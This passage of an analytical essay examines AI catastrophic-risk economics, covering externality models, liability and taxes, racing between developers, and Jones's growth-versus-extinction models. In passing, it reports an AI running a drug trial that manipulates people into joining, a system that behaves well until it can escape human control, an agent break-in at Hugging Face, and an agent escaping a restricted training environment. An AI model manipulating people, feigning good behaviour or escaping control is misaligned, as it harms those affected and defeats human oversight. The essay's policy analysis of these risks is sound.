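Nuclear weapons meet all of these conditions. They can deter an invasion, which makes governments willing to run unusual risks, and their purpose is to kill people in other countries. They are also hard to make safe, because much of the danger comes from bad decisions about using them. Garfinkel finds AI catastrophes easiest to understand when the systems resemble such weapons. He is much less persuaded by stories in which ordinary commercial systems gradually cause a disaster, because people are less willing to use a product the more dangerous it is, and everyone has some reason to fix it.

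Another participant in the discussion thought this too optimistic and pointed to the American bombers that carried nuclear weapons on patrol during the Cold War. US officials explicitly weighed the risk of accidents against military readiness. Several of the planes crashed, including one in Greenland in 1968, although none of the crashes caused a nuclear explosion. Denmark, which governed Greenland, had declared itself free of nuclear weapons and had every reason to oppose the flights, but it had no power to stop them. The United States later came to rely on missiles and submarines instead, which fits Garfinkel's view that dangerous technologies improve, but it had the chance to make that change because none of the accidents was fatal to the country.

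The hundred projects satisfy Garfinkel's list even though they are not weapons and nobody is safe from them. Each is worth 10 to its owner, imposes an expected loss of 1 on the owner and 99 on the others, and never becomes safer. A risk to the user can be small simply because each use adds little to the danger. The condition that the projects never become safer is the most doubtful for AI, because companies learn from their failures and repair them. But Garfinkel makes an exception for an early disaster that kills everyone before anyone can correct the technology.

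### Two economic models

Several economists have built the externality objection into formal models. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, describe an economy in which each industry can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and some industries that have adopted it would then be unable to switch back. Nobody knows at first whether there will be a disaster, but each year without one makes it less likely.

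An industry should switch to a new technology when the extra output it would get now is worth more than the expected loss from a disaster, which includes both the damage and the output it could have had from the old technology. Companies make the same calculation but count only the damage they would suffer themselves. The model assumes that this is never greater than the damage to society, so companies switch too early.

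Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20% chance that the technology is disastrous, an average wait of 20 years before the disaster, and damage of between one and five times an industry's output. The last industry should then switch after about 40 years if the new technology boosts growth slightly, and after almost 60 if the boost is larger. In their example of how companies behave, an industry that would do damage worth four times its output bears only twice its output itself. Solving their equations on that assumption shows the last company switching after about 30 years with the smaller boost and 40 with the larger one.

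Companies may also switch in the wrong order. AI-generated disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms, so an industry that ought to wait longest might be among the first to switch.

This model assumes that a company keeps everything it produces, so its gain share is 100% and any loss share below 100% makes it reckless. If the company kept only a fraction b of the output from either technology, it would behave like one that kept all its output but suffered 1/b times as much damage. A company that kept 2.2% of the output and bore 10% of the damage would act as if it faced about four and a half times society's losses, and would switch too late. The model describes well what happens when loss shares are smaller than gain shares. It cannot show that they are smaller for AI, because that result follows from its assumption about output.

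Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, come closer to Barnett's argument because they allow the developer to suffer the harm too. They compare a developer that is immune with one that is hurt exactly as much as a single household. In a world with 99 households, a planner who cared about everyone would count 100 shares of the harm, including the developer's, while the vulnerable developer would count only its own. That developer will therefore release an AI system whose expected harm is up to 100 times the highest level the planner would allow, the same gap as in the hundred-person case. Here too the developer captures the whole gain, since it is a monopolist and charges each household what the system is worth to that household.

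In this model, a developer whose own expected harm is large enough releases the system to a small group of users first and watches what happens. Guerreiro and colleagues see a real example in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026. This supports Barnett's claim that developers have their own reasons to be careful. But in the model, a planner would start testing at much lower levels of risk and test on fewer people.

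### Who pays for safety

Equal shares of the gain and the loss would not be enough to make developers spend the right amount on safety. In the earlier example, the technology has a total gain of 1 and a total loss of 99. If a developer has 2% of each, its decision about whether to go ahead will match society's. But if it could reduce the probability of catastrophe by one percentage point at a cost of 0.1, the reduction would be worth 1 to the world and only 0.02 to the developer. The developer would pay the whole 0.1, so it would not make the change.

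*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, describes the same problem in general form. A public good is something that everyone can use without leaving less for others, such as a stable climate. Markets may provide too little safety for the same reason that they provide too little research, and each company can hope to rely on the others' efforts. The developer also bears the cost of developing AI while most of the gains go elsewhere, so a developer with small and equal shares of the gains and the risks might build too little AI as well as build it too unsafely.

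*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that divides its computing power between improving its systems, making them safe and serving customers. In one version, developing AI at full speed carries a 25% probability of catastrophe. Moving computing power from customers to safety research, most of it early on, cuts this to 14% but gives customers 11.5% less service while the systems are advancing. Gan assumed these probabilities rather than estimating them. If the real trade-off were anything like this, most people would presumably accept it, but the company would lose revenue and receive only a small part of the benefit.

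This is a serious problem for the version of the overlap argument in which a developer's neglect of other people's gains offsets its neglect of their losses. The two offset each other in the decision to go ahead, but not in the decision about how safely to do it, which is what Founders Pledge and others complain about most.

### Liability, taxes and their limits

If developers bear too small a share of the losses, a government can raise that share by imposing a Pigouvian tax, set in advance according to the risk, or by letting victims sue afterwards.

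Raising the loss share to 100% is not always right. A developer that kept 2.2% of the gain and paid for all of the harm would accept a risk of only about 0.02% where society would accept 1%. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Gabriel Weil, a law professor and the leading advocate of liability for AI companies, gives a partial answer. Weil argues that if faster development is worth the risk, developers and their customers should be willing to continue at about the same pace, with the customers paying higher prices. This is plausible when every company faces the same liability, because customers who now pay far less than AI is worth to them could pay more. The argument is weaker for benefits to people who are not customers, such as patients who take a drug that a rival company developed from published AI research.

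Current American law falls well short of full liability. A victim usually has to prove that the developer failed to take a well-established precaution that would have prevented the injury. Weil would replace this with strict liability, under which the developer pays even if it took reasonable care, as the owner of a pet tiger does when it bites someone. Other legal scholars want lawsuits to play a smaller role. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) was a reply to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who see liability mainly as a way to fill gaps until proper regulation arrives.

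Liability is also limited because, as Weil puts it, there is "no one to bring a lawsuit over human extinction". Even in a lesser catastrophe, such as an AI system killing a million people, the damages would bankrupt the company, and a company that expects to be bankrupt has no financial reason to care whether the death toll is one million or ten million. Friedman, in *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. A developer worth $1 trillion could pay only a sixteenth of that. In an earlier version of the economic model above, by Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), liability likewise leads the developer to make the best choice for society only if there is no cap on what it has to pay.

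This matters more because most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate, according to Weil in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Weil therefore proposes that courts make developers pay for the risk of these catastrophes before they happen, by adding punitive damages when an AI system causes a small harm that could easily have been a disaster. In one of Weil's examples, an AI system running a drug trial cannot find enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into joining, which neither the developer nor the drug company wanted. Such a system might do much worse if it had more power.

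The proposal depends on how many near misses there are for each catastrophe. Weil calculates that punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest amount a company could insure if there are 1,000 near misses, but only ten times that amount if there are ten. Even with 1,000 near misses, no company could pay for the full loss from extinction. At $1 million a life, the deaths of eight billion people come to $8,000 trillion, or $8 trillion per near miss. A developer with a gain share of 2.2% would need to face only 2.2% of the loss, or $176 billion per near miss, which the richest companies might be able to pay. With ten near misses per extinction, that figure rises to $17.6 trillion.

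Nobody knows which ratio is nearer the truth. The most dangerous systems might also give the fewest warnings. Weil acknowledges that a system that understood its situation could behave well until it could escape human control. Courts would also have a hard task in a case like the Hugging Face break-in, because a judge would have to decide how likely it was that agents like OpenAI's could have caused a catastrophe. The penalties that California has requested do not depend on any such estimate.

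Insurance could make developers pay some of the cost of a catastrophe before it happens. The framework that Weil presented at Harvard College in February 2026 would require developers to carry more liability insurance as their models gain dangerous capabilities (Harvard College, 2026). A developer would then pay premiums every year, and its insurer would have a reason to inspect its safeguards. But Guerreiro and colleagues note that major insurers have been trying to exclude AI from the liability policies they sell to companies.

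In 2025, Friedman proposed that if a frontier AI developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all of it, the other frontier developers should have to cover the rest, with riskier companies paying more. The proposal is modeled on the state funds through which American insurers pay the claims of an insurer that fails. Suppose that five companies, each worth $1 trillion, shared responsibility for a $16 trillion disaster. Victims could recover up to $5 trillion instead of $1 trillion. The company at fault would still lose no more than its $1 trillion, so its own incentives would barely change. But the other four would have a strong reason to watch it, share safety research with it and press it to be careful. Friedman does not present this as a complete solution, and no companies or claimants would remain after an extinction.

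A tax avoids that difficulty because a government can collect it while everyone is still alive. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the right tax equals the expected damage that a company would do to other people. If an industry would do damage worth four times its output and suffer half of it, the tax would start at about 71% of the industry's output and fall to about 19% after 30 years without a disaster, using their figures for the smaller boost to growth. The high starting rate would keep most companies from adopting the technology early, as intended. But the tax is proportional to the probability of disaster, so a government that believed the risk was 2% would charge a tenth as much as one that believed it was 20%.

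Gan reports that the economist Chad Jones, in a 2025 paper on how much to spend on reducing AI risk, asks whether a tax on GPUs, the chips that run AI systems, should pay for safety research. That would fund some of the research that companies have too little reason to fund themselves. But a flat tax on chips would charge a careful developer as much as a careless one with the same number of chips, so it would do little to make either use its chips more safely.

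## Competition between developers, and disagreement about the risk

Two developers who would both die in a catastrophe can still push each other into taking more risk than either wants. Critics of the overlap argument think AI companies are doing this now. Barnett thinks the companies mainly disagree about how large the risk is and how much the benefits are worth.

### The exchange that followed Barnett's comment

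In reply to Barnett's May 2025 comment, a critic argued that fear of rivals drives the leaders of AI companies more than the prospect of shared prosperity does. OpenAI's founding and early funding owed much to Elon Musk's fear of what Google's leaders would do with AGI, and governments fear one another in the same way. Companies also face financial pressure, because one whose models are a few months behind may have to sell access to them at a loss while its competitors earn margins of 50%.

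According to the critic, a developer might reason that if AI kills everyone, the developer will die no matter who built it, and that its competitors are probably at least as dangerous. It might also reason that only the fastest company gets to control powerful AI, so a little more risk is worth taking for a better chance of winning. Each developer then counts only the risk it adds to what its rivals have already created, and the next one makes the same calculation from a higher level of risk.

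Barnett answered that Musk is unusual. Sundar Pichai of Google and Satya Nadella of Microsoft seemed to him to be conventional executives who want profits and market share and would not accept a much higher chance of extinction in order to dominate the world. He added that people would pursue AI eagerly even without competition, because it promises longer lives and extraordinary wealth.

The critic did not dispute the benefits, and opposed a permanent ban despite putting the chance of a disaster above 10%. They claimed that most company leaders who expect to build AGI would like a year or two for safety testing when they get close, but that competition between companies and between countries stops them from taking that time.

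Barnett then accepted that a small lead can decide whether a company goes bankrupt or makes enormous profits, that this encourages racing, and that AI would advance more slowly without competition. But he doubted that the best pace for society is much slower than the present one. He argued that export controls, tariffs and future regulation all hold AI back, and that politicians and lobbyists have an incentive to slow it down because they get the credit for doing so, while the delay harms the whole world.

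This claim is more modest than Barnett's original one. He first denied that there was a commons problem, but here he allows that there may be one and says that other forces roughly offset it. Those forces might offset its effect on speed, although Barnett gave no estimate of their size. They are less likely to offset its effect on safety, because a tariff on chips, like a flat tax on them, gives no company a reason to be more careful.

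The point about conventional executives also fails to rebut much of the critic's argument, because the winner of a commercial race gets profits that the loser does not. Those extra profits may matter little, though, to executives who are already rich.

### Two firms that would both die

Suppose that two firms are developing powerful AI and that a catastrophe would kill the leaders of both. Survival is worth 100 to each firm, and being first is worth another 20. If both firms are careful, the risk of catastrophe is 10% and each has an even chance of being first. Each firm that races adds two percentage points to the risk. A firm that races against a careful rival has an 80% chance of being first, and if both race, their chances are even again.

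If both firms are careful, each can expect 0.9 × (100 + 0.5 × 20), or 99. A firm that races alone can expect 0.88 × (100 + 0.8 × 20), or 102.1, while its careful rival can expect 91.5. If both race, each can expect 94.6.

| Expected value to firm A | Firm B is careful | Firm B races |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A is careful | 99 | 91.5 |
| Firm A races | 102.1 | 94.6 |

Firm A does about 3.1 better by racing, whatever firm B does, and the same is true of firm B. Both therefore race, and each ends up with 94.6 when it could have had 99. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises even though both firms know the risk exactly and neither can pass the harm to anyone else. People outside the firms lose too, since their chance of survival falls from 90% to 86% and they do not share the prize.

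The trap disappears if the prize for being first is below about 7.9, or about 8% of what survival is worth, because each firm's fear of its own death then keeps it careful even when its rival races. Barnett is right about firms like these only if the prize is that small. This is quite plausible for a billionaire who wants only money, but much less plausible for someone who believes that the winner will decide humanity's future, or that a particular rival would decide it badly.

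It is also implausible for a company run strictly for its shareholders, who lose everything whether the company goes bankrupt or the world ends. If coming second cost a firm everything, it would race even if that added 33 percentage points to the risk. If instead survival were worth 100 and the prize for winning were 20, it would stop racing once the added risk reached about 4.7 points.

The size of the prize needed depends on how much risk racing adds.

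| Risk added by each firm that races | Smallest prize that makes racing worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 0.2 percentage points | 0.7 |
| 2 percentage points | 7.9 |
| 5 percentage points | 21.7 |
| 10 percentage points | 52.6 |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth for AI. A company that skips a month of testing may believe it is in the top row, where almost any advantage justifies the risk.

Firms can fall into the trap even without a prize for winning if each thinks it is the safer one. Samuel Marks gave this kind of belief as one reason developers carry on. Suppose the leaders of each firm care only about survival, and put the risk at 5% if they win and 15% if their rival wins, with each racer again adding two points. By their own estimate, they have a 90% chance of surviving if both firms are careful and a 91% chance if they race alone. If the rival races, their chance is 85% if they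 stay careful and 86% if they race too. Both firms therefore race, although each would have preferred that both be careful.

Each firm believes it is safer than the other, and they cannot both be right. If each learned that the other was just as safe, neither would have a reason to race, so better information would solve the problem completely. But as long as they hold these beliefs, they are also in a prisoner's dilemma. Barnett's contrast between a dispute over facts and a failure of coordination is too sharp for this case, which involves both.

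An agreement could also solve the problem. In the original example, a firm always gains about 3.1 by racing, so a penalty of 4 for any firm that raced would keep both careful. If inspectors caught only half of all violations, the penalty would have to exceed 6.2.

### Earlier models of the race

Researchers studied such races long before the exchange with Barnett. The best-known model is *Racing to the Precipice*, which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2013. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a level of precautions between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its precautions, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose precautions of 0.6, its AI has a 60% chance of being safe and a 40% chance of causing a disaster in which every team loses everything.

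The teams differ from a single cautious planner because of enmity, the model's term for how much a team minds losing to a rival whose AI is safe. With enmity of 0, teams do not care who wins and all take full precautions, which is close to Barnett's picture. With enmity of 1, a rival's safe victory is as bad for a team as a disaster. The two firms in the earlier example have enmity of one sixth, because a firm that comes second gets 100 out of a possible 120.

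When the teams know one another's skill, the leader's precautions equal its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If it took any more, the second team would gain by cutting its own precautions and overtaking. With enmity of one sixth, a leader that was 0.1 ahead would choose precautions of 0.6 and accept a 40% chance of disaster. If it were 0.2 ahead, it could take full precautions. Close races are therefore more dangerous, even when the teams fear disaster just as much.

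One commenter on Sharpe's essay made a similar point about countries, arguing that if the United States slowed down without an agreement, China would catch up and both countries would have less room for safety work when it mattered most. Another commenter replied that China might gain such a large lead that it had more room for safety work than anyone before, or might slow down because it faced less pressure or had been copying American models.

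In *Racing to the Precipice*, the danger also tends to increase as teams learn more about one another's skill, because a team that knows exactly how far it trails can work out how much safety it would have to give up to win. This is a reason against having companies publish how capable their systems are, although an agreement to limit capabilities can hardly work without such figures.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield all worked at OpenAI when they wrote *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). The paper lists five factors that make companies more likely to cooperate instead of racing. Most of these factors have a counterpart in the two-firm example.

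| Factor | What it means | In the two-firm example |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each firm expects the other to cooperate | Makes no difference if the firms choose only once |
| Shared upside | Both gain a lot if both cooperate | Each gets 99 |
| Low exposure | A firm loses little if it cooperates and the other does not | It loses 7.5 |
| Low advantage | A firm gains little by exploiting the other's cooperation | It gains 3.1 |
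| Shared downside | Both lose a lot if neither cooperates | Each loses 4.4 |

Barnett's argument is mostly about the shared upside and downside, while the critic's is about exposure and the advantage of being ahead rather than behind. Both can be right about the factors they emphasise, and the outcome then depends on which factors are larger.

Trust makes no difference in the example because a developer does better by racing even when its rival is certain to be careful. Trust could matter more in practice. Askell and colleagues point out that AI development may have no endpoint, so companies are always trying to stay ahead. A company that broke an agreement about one model could then expect its rivals to retaliate when they develop the next.

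Askell and colleagues also acknowledge that being first may bring little advantage. A later entrant can use the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and in some industries this has outweighed the benefits of arriving early. They say their analysis covers the more pessimistic cases, in which being first brings at least a moderate advantage. They also believed that many AI companies would prefer a level of risk closer to what is best for society, a belief Barnett later questioned.

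### When the most optimistic developer sets the pace

Developers could take too much risk even if none of them cared about winning. Suppose five companies can each launch the same project, which is worthwhile only if the risk of catastrophe is below 10%. The true risk is 15%, and the companies estimate it at 8%, 13%, 15%, 18% and 21%. The average estimate is correct, and four companies hold back. But the company that estimated 8% goes ahead, and everyone faces the 15% risk.

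The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. The problem gets worse as the number of companies grows. If each has an independent 10% chance of badly underestimating the risk, the chance that at least one does so is 41% with five companies and 65% with ten. Sharing the danger does not help, because the company that goes ahead sincerely believes that doing so is safe.

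The critic thought this made the race worse, since the least worried companies raise the level of risk and the others then compete against them. Barnett replied that the curse does harm only when the project is bad, and that having several companies able to start a good project protects against one company's excessive caution. He also warned of the reverse problem. If any of five regulators could veto a good project, and each had a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting it, they would block it 41% of the time.

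The arithmetic is the same, but some mistakes are easier to correct than others. A regulator who wrongly blocks a project can approve it a year later, although people who needed its benefits in the meantime will have lost something, perhaps their lives. Nobody can reverse an extinction. The curse is therefore a stronger reason for caution about AI systems that might kill everyone than about, say, a new chatbot for schools.

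Excessive optimism is a kind of ignorance, so information is a better remedy for it than a tax. In the example, the five companies could solve the problem by showing one another how they reached their figures, since leaders who wanted to live would have good reason to act on what they learned. A tax or ban would still be useful if the most optimistic company refused to change its mind.

Disagreement about the risk also makes agreements harder to reach. Suppose that firm B in the two-firm example believes that racing adds no risk. B expects to get 99 whether both firms are careful or both race, so it sees nothing to gain from an agreement. Firm A, which knows the true risk, would gain 4.4 from one. Better information would give B a reason to negotiate, but it would not be enough to make the firms careful, because each would still want to race.

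Some evidence suggests that new information changes developers' minds. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published in September, Amodei (2026) wrote that slowing AI had made little sense in 2023 because the models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He changed his view because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because of the Hugging Face break-in. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents that behaved as badly could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

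But simple ignorance does not explain why Amodei was building AI before then. Sharpe quotes his October 2023 estimate of a 10% to 25% chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe. He may have thought the benefits were worth that risk, which would fit Barnett's view that the dispute is partly about values. He may also have thought that others would take the same risk less carefully.

Incentives may partly explain developers' optimism. People who consider AI too dangerous are less likely to start an AI company or stay at one, so the people making the decisions will tend to have lower estimates of the risk than equally well-informed people elsewhere. An executive whose fortune depends on the next model also has a reason to believe reassuring evidence about it. Outside evaluators could help with both problems. Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of them ongoing access much like an employee's,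 so they could check its safety practices and report incidents.

### Do developers ask for collective limits?

Barnett proposed testing the two explanations by looking at companies' lobbying. If companies wanted to slow down together but felt unable to do it alone, they would move as fast as they could while lobbying for measures that slowed everyone. In May 2025 he knew of no such lobbying, which he took as a sign that they did not want a much slower pace.

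The companies' statements up to then mostly fit his description. While leading OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever argued in *Governance of superintelligence* that stopping the creation of superintelligence would be risky and difficult, and might require something like global surveillance. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) wrote in June that safety advocates, including Anthropic, had concentrated on transparency laws, export controls on chips, and data about AI's effects on work. He added that this had felt like all that was possible. Export controls slow AI development in other countries, so a company that supports them is not asking for a limit on itself.

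Some of the industry's money has instead gone to Leading the Future, a political action committee that lobbies for policies friendly to the AI industry (Fortune, *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has been the committee's biggest donor.

The companies' public position changed during 2026. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*, OpenAI proposed an international body that could slow AI development, a few days after Anthropic called for the option of a pause. On 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that companies could not keep scaling "at maximum speed for much longer" with the safety methods they had. The Rundown AI noted that OpenAI had launched its Astra model only days earlier, with confident claims about its abilities.

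In his September essay, Amodei went further and wrote that "we must slow the pace" at which AI models improve. He wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments to seek a wider agreement that included authoritarian states. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a federal law that would include limits on how fast AI systems could improve themselves. Amodei called a commercial race to the bottom "very real" but still opposed a complete pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

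On 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. The limits could rise as safety methods improved, and a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. They argued that without shared rules, cautious companies would fall behind (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). In September, OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a restricted training environment, and said it had done so "at a real competitive cost".

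By Barnett's own test, these proposals are evidence against his view. Two of the leading developers are asking for limits on everyone while they continue to release new models, which is what he said they would do if they were caught in a race. The complaint about falling behind is especially strong evidence, because a company that disagreed with its rivals only about the facts would have no reason to mind slowing down alone. It might still want limits on its rivals, since its own people would die if a rival made a mistake. The September pause partly supports his view, since it shows that OpenAI will stop by itself when the danger is obvious enough.

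One reason to be cautious about this result is that the companies may be asking for limits because they now think the risk is higher, and Barnett could accept that the best pace has changed since 2025. The companies may also mean less than they say. Kanchwala reports in *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity* that Altman responded to calls for pacing by backing independent auditors and shared standards, but insisted that pacing does not mean stopping. Brockman's donations do not strictly contradict his proposal for limits, since a company can oppose some rules and want others, but the combination makes it harder to tell what OpenAI would support in practice.

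The leading company may also want limits to keep its lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei about the race to the bottom but objected to letting the industry police itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. This is a good reason for someone else to set the limits, but it does not show that the race is harmless. Suppose an agreement in the two-firm example keeps both firms careful and leaves firm A with a 70% chance of being first. Firm A can then expect 102.6 and firm B 95.4. Firm A gains much more, but both do better than the 94.6 each could expect from an even race.

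Katja Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, observed that Altman, Musk, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, all say that AI poses a huge risk, and asked why four powerful people could not simply agree to pause. If they have hardly tried, perhaps they do not want to. Part of the answer, according to Amodei's essay, is that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. Competition law generally restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. China's leaders would also have to take part in a full pause, though Grace doubted that this was as hopeless as people assume.

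An agreement would also need someone to enforce it. Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke it. In the two-firm example, a promise with no penalty changes nothing, because each firm still gains 3.1 by breaking it. OpenAI had said more about inspection and reporting in September, when its *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common measurements and incident-reporting protocols.

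The companies have begun to discuss what to measure. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported on 23 November that Pachocki had suggested perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. If a model always gives the correct next word a one in eight chance, its perplexity is eight, and a better model has a lower score. Pachocki published OpenAI's own scores. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes his admission that they give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but Pachocki thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed this. *Racing to the Precipice* suggests that rivals who can see how close they are may also cut their precautions. The benefit of publishing the scores depends on whether an agreement follows.

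Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's figures and offering to work on shared measures. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) also explained why a limit on perplexity alone would be easy to get round. Perplexity describes a model after its first stage of training, on large amounts of text, and leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which the model learns to solve scientific problems and write code. A company at the limit could keep making its systems more capable by putting more effort into reinforcement learning, and its rivals would have the same reason as before to keep up.

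## How much risk a population should accept when it also gets the gains

If AI companies agreed on a limit and kept to it, someone would still have to decide how much risk the limit should allow. This would be true even if the people who gain from AI were exactly the people at risk. Suppose everyone is alike, gets the same benefits from AI and would die in the same catastrophe, and one typical person decides for all of them. There is no externality in this case, but the decision is still a gamble, and the answers in published models range from stopping at once to accepting a 97% chance of death.

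### Growth against extinction

The model that Barnett cited in 2025 comes from Chad Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). Jones asks how long a society should keep using an AI technology that makes everyone richer but could kill them all. A journal later published the paper as *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024).

Each year of AI use raises consumption (roughly, what people spend on goods and services) at a rate g and carries a probability d of extinction. For simplicity, all the growth and risk arrive at once, and survivors keep their new level of consumption forever. A "year" of AI therefore measures how far society pushes the technology.

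After T years, consumption per person has risen from c₀ to c₀ × e^(gT), and the probability that everyone is still alive is e^(−dT). The typical person should choose T to maximise

e^(−dT) × u(c)

where u(c) is the welfare from consuming c in a year, and death counts as zero. The size of the population would multiply the whole expression, so it makes no difference to the choice. Eight billion people who share everything equally should take the same risk as one person alone.

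Another year of AI is worthwhile as long as

g > d × v(c), where v(c) = u(c) / (c × u′(c))

Here u′(c) is the extra welfare from a little more consumption, and v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Society should stop when v(c) reaches g/d.

American policymakers typically value a life at around $10 million. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, that comes to $250,000 a year, about six times the average American's consumption of $40,000. Jones therefore starts v, this ratio, at 6. He sets growth at 10% a year, five times the long-run American rate, and the risk at either 1% or 2% a year, figures he describes as "completely made up".

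In this example, another year of AI raises consumption by 10% in every future year but carries a 1% chance of losing those years. When a year of life is worth six years of consumption, the expected loss is 6% of a year's consumption for each future year. This is less than the 10% gain, so society should continue. But a year of life becomes more valuable as people get richer, and once it is worth ten years of consumption, the expected loss equals the gain.

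How soon that happens depends on the risk aversion coefficient, which measures how fast extra consumption loses value as a person gets richer. At a coefficient of 1, known as logarithmic utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, and the value of a year of life rises with the natural logarithm of consumption. For that value to go from 6 to 10, the logarithm has to rise by 4, so consumption has to grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. At 10% growth a year this takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction over that time is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about one third.

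At a coefficient of 2, each doubling of consumption adds half as much welfare as the one before. If today's consumption is 1, the value of a year of life at consumption c is 7c − 1. That value is 6 now and reaches 10 when consumption is 57% higher.

| Risk aversion coefficient | Years of AI | Consumption multiplied by | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
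| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, g/d is only 5. A year of life is worth more than that, so society should stop at once, whatever its coefficient. Stopping at once becomes the better choice at a yearly risk of about 1.7%. With logarithmic utility, society should run AI for 40 years if the risk is 1% and not at all if it is 2%, but nobody can measure the danger of AI precisely enough to tell these two risks apart.

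The coefficient matters so much because welfare has a ceiling when the coefficient is 2 or above. On Jones's scale, a person with a coefficient of 2 has a welfare of 6 today and could never get above 7, even with infinite consumption. To get infinite consumption instead of today's consumption for ever, that person should therefore accept a risk of death of at most one in seven (14%). With logarithmic utility there is no ceiling, so any risk short of certain death would be worth taking for infinite consumption. Jones finds that result unappealing and notes that much of economics uses coefficients above 1.

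The acceptable risk falls from 14% to 7% when Jones allows for ordinary growth of 2% a year, because people would then get richer even without AI. Houlden (2024) extends the model in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* and also finds that growth without AI weakens the case for accepting high risks.

### What longer lives change

AI might also cure diseases. In Jones's second model, society faces a one-time risk of extinction when it adopts AI. If it survives, consumption grows faster and the death rate may fall. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and life expectancy is 100 years, which AI might raise to 200. The table shows the highest risk of extinction that society should accept.

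| Risk aversion coefficient | 10% growth, 100-year lives | 10% growth, 200-year lives | Infinite consumption, 100-year lives | Infinite consumption, 200-year lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

For a cautious society, doubling lifespans justifies far more risk than any amount of wealth. The value of extra consumption is capped, but extra years of life are the same kind of good that extinction would take away. Jones discounts later years by 1% a year, so with a 1% death rate a person's future is worth 1/(0.01 + 0.01), or 50 years. Doubling lifespan halves the death rate, which raises that value to about 67 years. A person should accept up to a 25% risk of death for that gain, before counting any increase in wealth.

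Many estimates of the danger fall between the threshold for growth alone and the threshold for growth with longer lives. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. With a coefficient of 2, a 10% risk is twice what fast growth could justify, but only about a third of what would be acceptable if lifespans also doubled. Amodei's 2023 estimate of 10% to 25% also falls between these thresholds. So two people could agree on the danger and that everyone shares it, but still disagree about going ahead because only one expects AI to transform medicine.

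### Paying to make the gamble safer

Even a risk worth taking can be worth paying to reduce. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) asks what people would pay to reduce that risk if they cared only about their own lives. Someone who values their life at $10 million should pay up to $100,000 to remove a 1% chance of dying, which is more than annual US GDP per person ($85,000). As a rough comparison, Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's GDP, through reduced economic activity, in response to COVID-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%.

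How much they should spend depends on how far the spending reduces the risk. In the baseline case of the March 2025 draft, AI carries a 1% risk of extinction over ten years. Safety work could remove at most half of this risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Jones concludes that society should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which would cut the risk to 0.67%. He also ran 10 million simulations with risks between 0% and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP across the simulations and was at least 1% in about two thirds of them. In the other third, it was nearly always zero, because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it.

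The baseline figure looks too high on Jones's own assumptions. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost each person about $134,000, but cutting the risk by a third of a percentage point is worth only about $33,000 to someone who values their life at $10 million. The model appears to compare the cost of one year's spending with the benefit of ten years' spending. With all ten years' costs included, the same equations give optimal spending of 15.8% of GDP for a risk of 10%, and 8.3% for a risk of 5%. At a risk of 1%, optimal spending is zero unless safety research is more effective than Jones assumes.

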